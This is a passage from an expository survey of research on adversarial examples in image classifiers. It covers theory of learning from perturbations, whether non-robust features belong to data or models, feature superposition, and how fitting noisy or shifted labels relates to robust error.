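These experiments leave open how a faint perturbation could hold enough information to train a classifier. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, gave the first mathematical explanation, for a much simpler network with one trainable hidden layer and two classes, labelled +1 and −1. They assume that training takes infinitely small steps and never stops. They also assume that the training images are nearly orthogonal, meaning that multiplying any two of them value by value and adding up the products gives a number close to zero.

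Under these conditions the trained network makes the same decisions as a linear classifier. For a new image z, its prediction is the sign of

$$f^{\mathrm{bdy}}(z)=\sum_{k}\lambda_k\,y_k\,\langle x_k,z\rangle,$$

where x_k and y_k are the training images and their labels, the λ_k are positive weights, and ⟨x_k, z⟩ is the sum of products just described, a measure of how similar the two images are. The network in effect compares z with every training image and lets each one vote for its own class.

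The most effective L2 attack on this classifier moves an image in the direction

$$\sum_k \lambda_k\,y_k\,x_k$$

if the target is +1, and in the opposite direction if it is −1. This is a weighted sum of the training images, with one class added and the other subtracted. Every perturbation is thus a faint composite of the whole training set, which is why it can look like noise and still contain information about the classes.

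Now suppose someone trains a second network on the perturbed images, with the target classes t_n as labels. If these images are still nearly orthogonal, its prediction is the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n\,t_n\,\langle x_n,z\rangle}{\sum_n\lambda'_n}\;+\;\varepsilon\,\frac{f^{\mathrm{bdy}}(z)}{\big\lVert\sum_k\lambda_k y_k x_k\big\rVert},$$

where the λ′_n are the second network's positive weights. The sum on the left comes from what the pictures visibly show. With random targets, similar pictures receive conflicting labels, so their contributions partly cancel. The part on the right comes from the perturbations and is the first network's own score, multiplied by a positive number. Here nothing cancels. A perturbation towards +1 has the label +1, its mirror image has the label −1, and both teach the same thing.

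For a test image that is weakly similar to many training images, the perturbation part is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of images. Given enough images and input values, the two networks then make the same prediction with at least 99.99% probability. The guarantee can fail for a test image that closely resembles a few training images and isn't weakly similar to many others, because the wrong labels on those few may determine the outcome.

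The assumptions are far from practice. The perturbation budget must shrink as the dataset grows to keep the perturbed images nearly orthogonal, so a hundred times more images means a budget ten times smaller. The main theorem also covers only random targets. With permuted labels and two classes, every image would get the other class's label and the visible parts would no longer cancel, so Kumano and colleagues must also assume that ordinary classifiers focus on non-robust features. The proof is therefore weakest for the permuted-label experiment, which is the best evidence for the feature account.

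They also add perturbations to random noise instead of photographs, so no useful object in the background can help the second network. In this setting they prove agreement for any input with high probability, but the proof requires the number of input values to exceed the square of the number of noise images. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, which would allow only 55 noise images. In experiments with deep networks, training on noise perturbed by an L2 attack gave 27.9% accuracy on MNIST and 30.2% on Fashion-MNIST, but 10.2% on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing. When they perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs instead, accuracy was 77.1% with random targets and 42.8% with permuted ones. Attacks that changed only a few pixels still gave 54.9% with random targets, but only 16.8% with permuted ones.

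Later that year, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removed most of these restrictions. Its theorems hold for any data distribution, perturbation budget and length of training, and they use a standard one-step gradient attack. But they require a very wide hidden layer. Each weight then barely moves during training, so the network behaves almost linearly around its starting point, which makes the mathematics tractable. The required width grows with at least the square of the number of input values. For CIFAR-10 that square is about 9.4 million. In a small test with 100 input values, however, 100 hidden units were enough.

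The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a remainder that matters less as the number of input values grows. Training images that resemble the perturbed image now count for more in the sum. The two networks agree on a test image if it lies far enough from both of their decision boundaries and if simplified formulas for their outputs have the same sign. The second condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. Kumano and colleagues show that it holds when the test image is consistently more similar to one class than to the other, but their theorems don't establish how many real photographs meet it. They also note that their two-layer analysis covers only sums of raw images, whereas deep networks probably also respond to more abstract features.

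The theorems in both papers concern whether the second network agrees with the first, not whether either is right. In one of the earlier paper's experiments, the original data were random noise with random labels, so no feature could predict the label of a new sample. A network trained on perturbed noise nevertheless matched 99% of the original labels, compared with about 50% when the noise was not perturbed. It had recovered what the first network had memorised, much as in Wallace's example with 32 points. The theory thus explains how perturbations can pass on what a network has learned, whether or not it is useful. The evidence that it is useful still comes from accuracy on new photographs.

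## Are non-robust features properties of the data or of the model?

Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as derived from patterns in the data distribution, which would mean the weakness exists before anyone trains a classifier. But every perturbation in their experiments came from attacking a trained network. If the fragile patterns belong to the data, a robust classifier has to give up some useful information, whereas if they belong to particular networks, a better design might remove the vulnerability without reducing accuracy.

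### A definition that every dataset satisfies

Nakkiran calls the 2019 definition "vacuous". The definition counts any function from images to numbers as a feature, and for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. In the earlier example, the strong input value is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. A second function could return this value unchanged when it is exactly 1 or −1, and flip its sign otherwise. The two functions agree on every cat and dog in the data, so both have ρ = 1. But an attacker who lowers a cat's value from 1 to 0.999 changes the second function's output from 1 to −0.999, so the second function is non-robust.

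The same trick works on any dataset, so the statement that CIFAR-10 has non-robust features does not, by itself, tell us anything about CIFAR-10. No ordinary network would learn such an odd function, but to rule it out we have to specify which functions count. The obvious choice is the functions that some kind of network learns, but then the definition describes both the data and the network. Nakkiran would prefer an intrinsic definition, one that depends only on the geometry of the data distribution and not on the family of classifiers or the training sample, but knows of no satisfactory one.

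Later work has not settled on one meaning of "feature". *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* defines a useful feature as one that a given model has learned. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* starts with "data features", which correlate with the data distribution, but ends by arguing that a dataset does not uniquely determine its features, because they also depend on how a network processes the input.

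### A robust feature mixed with a fragile one

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, found a different fault. He worked with linear features, which are weighted sums of the input values. For these, the correlation with the label under attack has an exact formula:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a\rVert_*}{\lVert a\rVert_\Sigma}.$$

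Here a is the list of weights. The term ‖a‖_Σ is the root mean square of the weighted sum, which rescales the feature to the standard size. The term ‖a‖_* is how far an attacker can shift the weighted sum per unit of budget. For an L∞ budget, it is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Suppose a second input value is 0.05 or −0.05 at random, whatever the animal. Multiplying it by 20 gives it an average square of 1, but it remains useless. Adding the result to the strong value and dividing by √2 keeps the average square at 1. This mixed feature has a correlation with the label of 1/√2, or about 0.71, all of which comes from the strong value. An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.1 can shift the mixed feature by 0.1 × (1 + 20)/√2, or about 1.48, which lowers the correlation to about −0.78. The mixed feature therefore counts as useful and non-robust, even though its only predictive part, the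 strong value, is robust.

Goh contrasts this mixture with a sum of many fragile features that each barely predict the class. If a hundred features each have a correlation of 0.1 with the label and are otherwise unrelated to one another, their sum has a correlation of about 0.71 with the label, the same as the mixture's. An attack on the sum reverses the predictive part itself, which is closer to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. When Goh examined the main directions in which CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs vary, he found no single direction that was both useful and non-robust. The finer patterns were less robust but also less useful, and he had to combine many of them to get a feature that was both.

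The definition can't separate these two cases. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the permuted-label experiment can, because a classifier that learned from mixtures like Goh's would have failed on ordinary images. They agree with Goh that a more precise definition is still missing.

The reply deals with Goh's mixture but not with Nakkiran's complaint. The experiment shows that the perturbations contain something a convolutional network can learn and use on new photographs, but it does not show whether other kinds of learner could use it.

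### Do the patterns help networks that learn without labels?

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* by changing the training method. They note that a classifier will learn to rely on a meaningless mark stamped on the training images of one class, so the fact that a pattern helps a classifier is weak evidence that the pattern is meaningful. They propose that a truly useful feature should help under several training methods.

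They compared ordinary supervised training with three self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels. SimCLR trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. MAE trains it to fill in hidden patches, and DDPM, a diffusion model, trains it to remove added noise. After each kind of training, they used labels to fit a linear classifier to the network's internal outputs and measured its test accuracy. A feature's relative usefulness is that accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches with the original images, and its overall score is the lowest relative usefulness across the four methods.

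Li and colleagues used supervised networks to make robust and non-robust versions of two image collections, following the method of Ilyas and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, the robust version scored 0.791 overall and the non-robust version 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the non-robust version had a relative usefulness of 0.645 under supervised training. For the diffusion model, its relative usefulness was only 0.141, compared with 0.861 for the robust version.

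Non-robust patterns taken from self-supervised networks were just as specialised. When trained on patterns from a contrastive (SimCLR) network, another contrastive network reached 60.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but a supervised network reached only 18.7% and a masked autoencoder 10.1%, which is no better than guessing. Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks of different architectures but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

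The evidence is less one-sided than their title implies. SimCLR's relative usefulness on the non-robust CIFAR-10 images was 0.433. Their contrastive classifier scored 78.5% on ordinary images, so this corresponds to an accuracy of about 34%, well above chance. The poor transfer also depended on how the attack was designed. An attack on the full contrastive objective cut classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, but a simplified attack that only pushed the network's output away from its original value cut it to 33.2%.

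The test also puts self-supervised methods at a disadvantage. In the non-robust images, the visible object has little to do with the label, and only a faint pattern predicts it. Self-supervised training doesn't use labels, so nothing in it favors keeping the faint pattern over the object. The methods' failure shows that the pattern is hard to learn without labels, but the pattern still predicts them, which is all the 2019 definition requires.

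Li and colleagues more directly challenge the idea that robustness comes from the data. They trained ordinary classifiers on robustified images and attacked them with AutoAttack at an L2 budget of 0.5. Augmenting the training images with random flips and crops raised robust accuracy from 8.24% to 19.49%, but standard accuracy only from 77.82% to 81.79%. Since the dataset was the same, the training procedure accounts for more than half of the 19.49%. A self-supervised contrastive network trained on a robustified set had a robust accuracy of 0.23% at an L∞ budget of 4/255.

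### Features that share space inside a network

A newer explanation attributes the fragility to how networks store features. Many researchers treat a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. A layer with 20 activations has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. But if few features are active at once, the network can store many more by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

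Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, define it formally. A set of M features with directions v₁ to v_M in d dimensions is in superposition if M is larger than d, at least two of the directions are not at right angles, and a decoder can still recover approximately how active each feature is. The overlap causes interference. If a_i is the activity of feature i and every direction has length 1, the network's reading of feature j is

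$$a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,\langle v_j,v_i\rangle .$$

Suppose the "cat" direction overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other feature directions, and an attacker can change any feature's activity by at most 0.1. Raising "cat" directly adds 0.1 to its reading. Raising the other 50 as well adds another 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. None of the 50 needs to correlate with cats in the data, so the perturbation can look like noise. On this account, the same feature could be robust in one network, where its direction is orthogonal to those that affect the decision, and fragile in another, where it overlaps with them.

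To test this, Stevinson and colleagues built an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class and the class with the largest total is correct. This let them recompute the true class after every perturbation. The network passed the inputs through a layer with fewer dimensions than there were classes. PGD found perturbations that closely matched the directions predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. With a two-dimensional layer, robust accuracy fell from 75.8% for four classes to 11.1% for eight. When the layer instead had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because any perturbation that changed the prediction also changed the true class. In this task, the vulnerability came from compression inside the network.

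The networks' arrangement of features still depended on which inputs tended to be active together in the data. When inputs varied independently, networks trained from different random starts arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When the inputs for neighbouring classes tended to be active together, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% transferred. Attacks can therefore transfer without a fragile pattern that predicts the class, because similar data can lead networks to pack their features in similar ways.

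The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer before the output. They then checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on classes other than the original and the target. When the narrow layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the correlation was 0.89, but standard accuracy was only 58.7%. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3% and the correlation dropped to 0.16. Interference in the last layer therefore explains little about attacks on the more accurate network, though it may matter in earlier layers. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that vulnerability requires it.

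Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. As they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them and became more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped where features were packed in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced both the vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension.

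Nobody can yet measure superposition directly in a full-sized network, let alone change it, so for ResNet-18 Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a small number of active features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. A PGD attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a one-step attack raised it only to 128. Gorton and Lewis accept that these measures are indirect and that other causes may contribute.

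The feature account would also predict the result for adversarially trained networks, since a network that drops its non-robust features has fewer features to store. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, tested this link in the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features multiplied by 6 and 70 faint ones multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 faint features at all four levels of rarity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at two of those levels. However, the contrast between strong and faint features was extreme, and the attack's budget, a tenth of the average input's length, was about 1, which is five times the largest value a faint feature could take. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them, so "non-robust" here means faint and easily swamped, and doesn't imply that a feature predicts a label.

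### Sorting adversarial examples by their effect on other networks

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a measure of how far an individual adversarial example relies on features of the data. The researchers train four more networks with the same architecture and training procedure as the attacked network but different random starts. They average the four networks' output probabilities for the original image and for the adversarial one, and measure how much the two averages differ using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure for comparing sets of probabilities. They divide the result by the average distance between ordinary images of the two classes involved. If a dog perturbed towards "cat" scores 1, the four networks' averaged output changes as much as it typically does between ordinary images of dogs and cats. The researchers class an example as an adversarial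 bug if its score is close to 0, which means the perturbation hardly changes the other networks' output.

They applied the measure to ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10, using 100-step targeted PGD. The table gives the share of successful adversarial examples that scored below 0.1. One of the networks was trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

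| L∞ budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, nearly every successful attack on an ordinary network also affected its sibling networks. For the adversarially trained network, this was true only at about 32/255. SAM reduced the share of bugs but did not make the features more robust. The smallest L∞ change that altered the features averaged 0.013 with or without SAM, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training.

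The researchers also attacked a network trained on a robustified set. At 8/255 its robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network, and only 9.6% of the successful examples scored below 0.1. So the network used non-robust features even though the dataset was meant to exclude them. When the researchers built a second robustified set with this network, the images looked like those made with an ordinary network. They infer that robust features are partly built out of non-robust ones, so a dataset alone can't force a network to use the robust version.

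The measure assumes that whatever affects all the sibling networks is a feature of the data. This has some support, since training on ordinary adversarial examples with random target labels gave 62.0% test accuracy, compared with 11.3% for examples built not to transfer. But the siblings share an architecture and a training procedure as well as a dataset. If they also pack their features in similar ways, as in the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, a perturbation could affect all of them without containing anything that predicts the class. The researchers themselves expect the assumption to fail where separate training runs produce very different networks.

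### What a testable definition would need

To claim that non-robust features are properties of the data, one has to specify which functions count as features before attacking a network. Goh's formula does this for linear functions. It uses only the images, the labels and the perturbation budget, so anyone who applies it to the same data with the same budget gets the same answer. Deep networks compute far more complicated functions, for which finding the worst perturbation exactly is usually impractical. A definition that covers them would also have to exclude functions like Nakkiran's, which change sign just outside the data.

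A dataset would also have to be able to fail the test. The artificial task with an uncompressed layer is a natural check, because every successful attack there changed the true class. A definition that identified non-robust features in that task would pick out something other than a cause of adversarial examples. The definition would also have to depend on whether an attack reverses the predictive part of a feature, which the permuted labels test indirectly, and not only on the feature's total correlation under attack.

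The remaining requirement concerns which learners can learn the pattern. A fairer version of the test by Li and colleagues would give the labels to every learner and vary the architecture, training objective and augmentation. If very different learners all extracted the same fragile pattern from one permuted set and used it to classify new photographs, it would be reasonable to say the pattern is in the data. If only convolutional networks trained with cross-entropy could do this, the vulnerability might disappear with a different kind of network.

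## Can wrong labels in the original data make a classifier vulnerable?

Networks usually train until they give almost every training image its assigned label, even where an annotator made a mistake. The network can still do well on new images, which statisticians call benign overfitting. The noisy-data claim is that fitting the mistakes still makes the network easier to attack.

### Black and white squares

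Nakkiran built a dataset of images the size of CIFAR-10 photographs, each either all white (every value 1) or all black (every value −1). He then added random noise of up to 0.1 to every value and gave 10% of the images the wrong label. A classifier that averages the values and checks the sign can tell black from white even if an attacker moves every value by up to 0.9, because no white value starts below 0.9 and no black value starts above −0.9. Nakkiran argues that these data have no non-robust features under any reasonable definition based on the data alone.

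He trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A perturbation of 0.01, half a percent of the distance from black to white, was then enough to change its prediction for almost every test image.

About 1,000 of the training images had the wrong label. A white image labelled "black" differs from the correctly labelled white images only in its faint pixel noise, so the network can fit it only by letting the noise outweigh the brightness. Nakkiran explains this in terms of the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Fitting the wrong labels requires a large constant, which lets an attacker change the output with a small amount of well-chosen noise. The example needs both wrong labels and pixel noise, because no network could give identical white images different labels, and a network trained only on correct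 labels would not need to use the pixel noise.

The network learns the difference in brightness first, because that difference explains 90% of the labels. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. In later passes, it fitted the wrong labels and lost its robustness.

Engstrom and colleagues welcomed the example as a demonstration that overfitting can produce adversarial examples, but said it does not contradict their main claim.

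### A theorem about fitting every label

Sanyal and colleagues proved that, for some kinds of data, any classifier that fits noisy labels exactly must be vulnerable. They assume that much of the data lies in a limited number of small balls. Let ζ be the set of their centres, |ζ| the number of balls and ρ their radius. For some positive numbers c₁ and c₂, the condition is

$$\Pr\Big[\bigcup_{s\in\zeta}B_\rho(s)\Big]\ge c_1,\qquad \Pr\big[B_\rho(s)\big]\ge\frac{c_2}{|\zeta|}\ \text{ for every } s\in\zeta.$$

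The balls together contain at least a share c₁ of the data, and no ball is too sparse. Each ball must also contain only one true class. Now draw m training examples and flip each label with probability η. If

$$m\ \ge\ \frac{|\zeta|}{\eta\,c_2}\,\log\frac{|\zeta|}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has a robust error of at least c₁ at a perturbation budget of 2ρ.

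In the proof, a randomly drawn training example has probability at least ηc₂/|ζ| of both landing in a given ball and getting a wrong label. With m examples, every ball probably contains at least one wrong label. Any two points in a ball are at most 2ρ apart, so an attacker can move any test image in the ball onto the mislabelled training image, where the classifier has learned to give the wrong answer.

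The squares meet these conditions with two balls of radius 0.1, one around pure white and one around pure black, and c₁ = c₂ = 1. At 10% label noise, 106 training images are enough for 99% confidence that any classifier that fits all the training labels can be fooled on every test image with a budget of 0.2. But Nakkiran's network failed at a budget of 0.01, a twentieth of that. The theorem covers only attacks that land on a mislabelled training image, so the network must also have given wrong answers well away from those images.

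### Noisy labels in MNIST and CIFAR-10

Sanyal and colleagues first tested the claim on a task much like the squares. They took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1 from MNIST, made 4,000 training images by adding random noise to them, and flipped some of the labels. They then trained a small network and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD at an L∞ budget of 64/255.

When the pixel noise had a variance of 0.1, the images of each digit were too alike for the network to fit the wrong labels, and both standard and robust error stayed low. At a variance of 0.5, the network fit all the wrong labels, and robust error rose more than standard error. The effect was clearest at a variance of 0.3, where robust error climbed quickly once the network began to fit wrong labels, while standard error remained very low.

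Most adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images in the network's internal representation, as the proof would predict. After 20 training steps, the network had fitted the correct labels but not the wrong ones, and it had far fewer adversarial examples than after 160 steps, when it had fitted both.

Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to a share of the training images in the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST, and ResNet-18, DenseNet-121 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10. As the noise rate rose, robust error increased sharply and standard error much more slowly. Paleka and Sanyal estimate from the DenseNet-121 results that robust error reached 80% at an L∞ perturbation budget of 0.004 with 10% noise, and at only 0.001 with 70% noise. The larger budget is about one step of an 8-bit colour value. Sanyal and colleagues warn that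 someone could slip wrong labels into a dataset to make the resulting models easy to attack without lowering their test accuracy.

### What robust training leaves unfitted

If fitting wrong labels causes vulnerability, a robust network should not fit all of them. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST, then trained one network normally and another adversarially. The normally trained network fitted every label, while the adversarially trained one disagreed with the given labels on 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels.

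This evidence is weaker than it first appears. 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000, and about 8,100 of those would have received a wrong label. If the network trained on the full set, it fitted most of the wrong labels despite the adversarial training.

Sanyal and colleagues also found real labelling mistakes in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Ordinary networks had fitted all the mistakes the researchers identified, while networks trained adversarially, or with a related method called TRADES, had fitted none. But the researchers say they inspected the robust models' training errors by hand, which would miss any mistake a robust model had fitted.

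Robust training also leaves some correctly labelled images unfitted. These tend to be atypical, such as an unusual kind of cat. The researchers identified them by their memorisation score, which measures how much less likely a network is to classify an image correctly if that image is left out of its training set. A rare cat and a mislabelled dog both get high scores, because the rest of the training data doesn't help with either. But the test set may contain more rare cats, and a network that doesn't fit the ones in training will misclassify those too.

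This may explain some of the standard accuracy that adversarial training loses. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, Sanyal and colleagues report the following accuracies on unmodified images.

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, L2 budget 0.25 | Adversarial training, L2 budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test set | 95.25% | 92.77% | 81.62% |
| Training set | 99.98% | 97.23% | 86.03% |

Ilyas and colleagues would attribute the loss of accuracy to discarded non-robust features instead, and these figures fit either explanation. Benign Adversarial Training, a later method described in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), tries to recover the accuracy by fitting the helpful atypical images and reducing the influence of the harmful ones. Its developers found that fitting the helpful ones improved standard accuracy but made little difference to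 robustness.

### A law for any data distribution

The theorem's assumption about single-class balls is hard to justify for photographs. Paleka and Sanyal measured distances between CIFAR-10 images and found that images from different classes are not much further apart than images from the same class. Their own law, published in 2022, drops the assumption. Choose any bounded region C of the input space, let μ(C) be the share of the data inside it, and let N be the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover it. If

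$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(C)\,\eta}\,\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the noisy labels has a robust error of at least μ(C)/4 at a budget of ρ.

The proof again relies on finding a wrong label in each ball, except the sparse ones. At least half of the data in C belongs to one class, and the denser balls contain at least half of that class's data in C, which gives the factor of a quarter.

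The drawback is that the number of balls, and so the amount of data required, grows exponentially with the number of input values. For MNIST at a budget of 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the training set would need about 10⁷⁸⁴ images, but experiments show the effect with 50,000.

In high dimensions a classifier can fit wrong labels and stay robust, so a better proof could not close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal show this with data spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions. They fit 1.01^d noisy examples, about 19 trillion if d is 3,072, with a classifier that is correct everywhere except at the mislabelled points. These points are so far from almost all other data that an adversary can move few test points onto one, and robust error tends to zero as d grows.

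Perhaps photographs occupy only a few of the available dimensions, which would reduce the number of balls. If they occupied k dimensions, producing the same robust error with a budget four times smaller would take about 4^k times as much noise. In the DenseNet-121 results, seven times as much noise was enough, so k would be about 1.4. Paleka and Sanyal consider that unrealistic for CIFAR-10, so the law can't explain the experiments without further assumptions about how networks learn.

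### How a network fits a wrong label

The missing factor is inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to prefer some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Sanyal and colleagues had already shown that it matters, in a construction where the data lie in short intervals along a line. A classifier based on the binary digits of the nearest whole number cannot fit the wrong labels, and its standard and robust error are both zero. Classifiers that cut the line into intervals can fit every wrong label with a standard error of zero, but given enough data their robust error is at least 10%, however small the perturbation budget.

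Paleka and Sanyal add an example in which both types of classifier fit every label. The data lie on a line in a plane, and an attacker can also move points off the line. One classifier gives the wrong answer only at the mislabelled points, so few other points are vulnerable. The other gives the wrong answer throughout a T-shaped region at each mislabelled point. The region's narrow stem touches the line at that point, and its wide head lies just above the line. A small upward push moves any data point under the head into the region, so a handful of wrong labels can make much of the data vulnerable.

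They found a similar shape in a real network. They drew 50 points in three dimensions, with almost no variation in the third, flipped 10% of the labels, and trained a network with 1,000 hidden units until it fitted them all. Moving almost any point by 0.04 in the third dimension could change its prediction, but a much smaller area within the plane of the data was close to a mislabelled point. A similar effect could explain why Nakkiran's network failed at 0.01 instead of 0.2, though nobody has proved it. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that for networks with one hidden layer, the amount of data needed to guarantee vulnerability grows only polynomially with the size of the network and the input.

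### Random mistakes and human ones

The theorems assume that labels are wrong at random. Paleka and Sanyal prove that an adversary who chose which images to mislabel would have only a limited advantage. Random mislabeling causes at least half as much robust error as the worst possible choice of images, provided the random case is allowed twice the perturbation budget and a training set larger by roughly a logarithmic factor.

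Paleka and Sanyal found that networks trained to fit human labelling mistakes had lower robust error than networks trained to fit random ones, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They used versions of the datasets that other researchers had relabelled by majority vote among three annotators, which left about 9% and 40% of the labels wrong. They trained ResNet-34s to fit these human labels, labels with the same rate of random errors, and the original labels. On CIFAR-10, the network that fitted the human mistakes was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

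Mistakes in 9% of CIFAR-10's labels hardly change a network's robustness, probably because annotators mostly mislabel atypical images. The mislabelled images had higher memorisation scores than average, and a wrong label on an image unlike any other puts few test images at risk. The mistakes in the original labels are therefore unlikely to be the main reason that a network is vulnerable, which weakens the noisy-data claim for ordinary datasets.

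### Exact fitting in recent theory

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, studied the prediction of numbers instead of classes, where noise means random error in the training values. They consider every method whose predictions come within δ of all the training values, with δ = 0 for an exact fit. Without an attack, earlier work had shown that an exact fit need not slow the rate at which predictions improve with more data. Under an attack with budget ε, Peng and Yang prove that the worst-case error includes an extra term, the average over test points x of

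$$\mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,\lVert X_i-x\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big(|\xi_i|-\delta\big)_+^2,$$

where X_i is a training input, ξ_i is the error in its value, and the + sign means that negative numbers count as zero. The term depends on the worst training error within the attacker's reach. A loose fit removes most of it. More data can make it larger, because more training points come within reach and the worst of them is likely to be worse, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

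The result covers every method that fits the training data closely, whereas earlier regression results covered only particular methods. It has the same limitation as the law of Paleka and Sanyal, since the term is small if few training points lie within the perturbation budget of a test point. The term is also zero if the training values contain no errors.

Other theory suggests that the training method also matters. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) contrasts two earlier results. Hao and Zhang (2024) showed that certain regression models that fit noisy data have large Lipschitz constants and high robust error. Chen and colleagues (2023) proved that adversarially trained linear classifiers can overfit and still achieve near-optimal standard and robust error if the perturbations are moderate.

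### Vulnerability without wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues say that removing wrong labels is not enough to make a network robust. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, a fixed rule determined every label, so none were wrong, but the compressed networks were still vulnerable.

Sanyal and colleagues think part of the remaining vulnerability comes from how a network represents its inputs. They give an example with correct labels in which small discs of two classes lie on either side of a diagonal line. A straight boundary separates the classes perfectly but passes close to some discs, while a staircase-shaped boundary stays away from all of them. The guaranteed robust error of the straight boundary is just 0.05%, so the example shows only that such a difference in robustness is possible.

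Their experiment on CIFAR-100 is more informative. Each image has a fine label, such as a particular animal, and a coarse label for the group that animal belongs to. They trained one ResNet-50 on the coarse labels and another on the fine ones, then added up the second network's outputs within each group to get a coarse prediction. The second network had a lower robust error at every perturbation budget they tested. More detailed labels had improved robustness even though they had not corrected any labels.

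Ilyas and colleagues separated the two causes more directly with their robustified dataset, in which they changed the images but kept the labels. Any mistakes in CIFAR-10's original labels remained, yet ordinary training on the new set produced a much more robust classifier. Wrong labels may still contribute to the remaining vulnerability, but they can't explain that improvement.

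## How could an adversarial image carry a wrong label when nobody mislabelled it?

Annotators' mistakes explain little of the vulnerability of networks trained on CIFAR-10, but the shifted-label claim doesn't depend on them. Dong and colleagues assume that an attack changes P(Y|x) while the assigned label stays the same, and from this they derive a minimum share of wrong labels.

The argument first appeared in *Double Descent in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021). The machine-learning conference NeurIPS published a later version, with a more detailed proof, in 2022. The 2021 version defines the true probabilities for an image as those a group of experts would give.

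### From shifted probabilities to wrong labels

To measure the mismatch, Dong and colleagues use the total variation distance. For two sets of class probabilities P and Q, it is

$$\lVert P-Q\rVert_{TV}=\max_{J}\,\lvert P(J)-Q(J)\rvert=\tfrac12\sum_{j}\lvert P(j)-Q(j)\rvert ,$$

where j is a class and J is any group of classes. The distance is the largest disagreement between P and Q about how likely any group of classes is. It is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no class in common.

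In a symmetric example, a clean image belongs to its class with certainty, and the perturbation moves probability η from that class to the other K − 1 classes in equal shares. With ten classes and η = 0.1, a clean image of a dog has probability 1 of being a dog. After the perturbation, that probability is 0.9, and each of the other nine classes has about 0.011. The total variation distance between the two label distributions is half of 0.1 + 9 × 0.011, or about 0.1.

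If the trainer labels many copies of this perturbed image "dog", about one label in ten is wrong, the same share as the distance. In general, the share of labels that can match is at most 1 minus the total variation distance. Lemma 4.2 applies this to a dataset D of N examples. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$p_e(D)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_x\lVert P(\tilde Y|x)-P(Y|x)\rVert_{TV}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}} .$$

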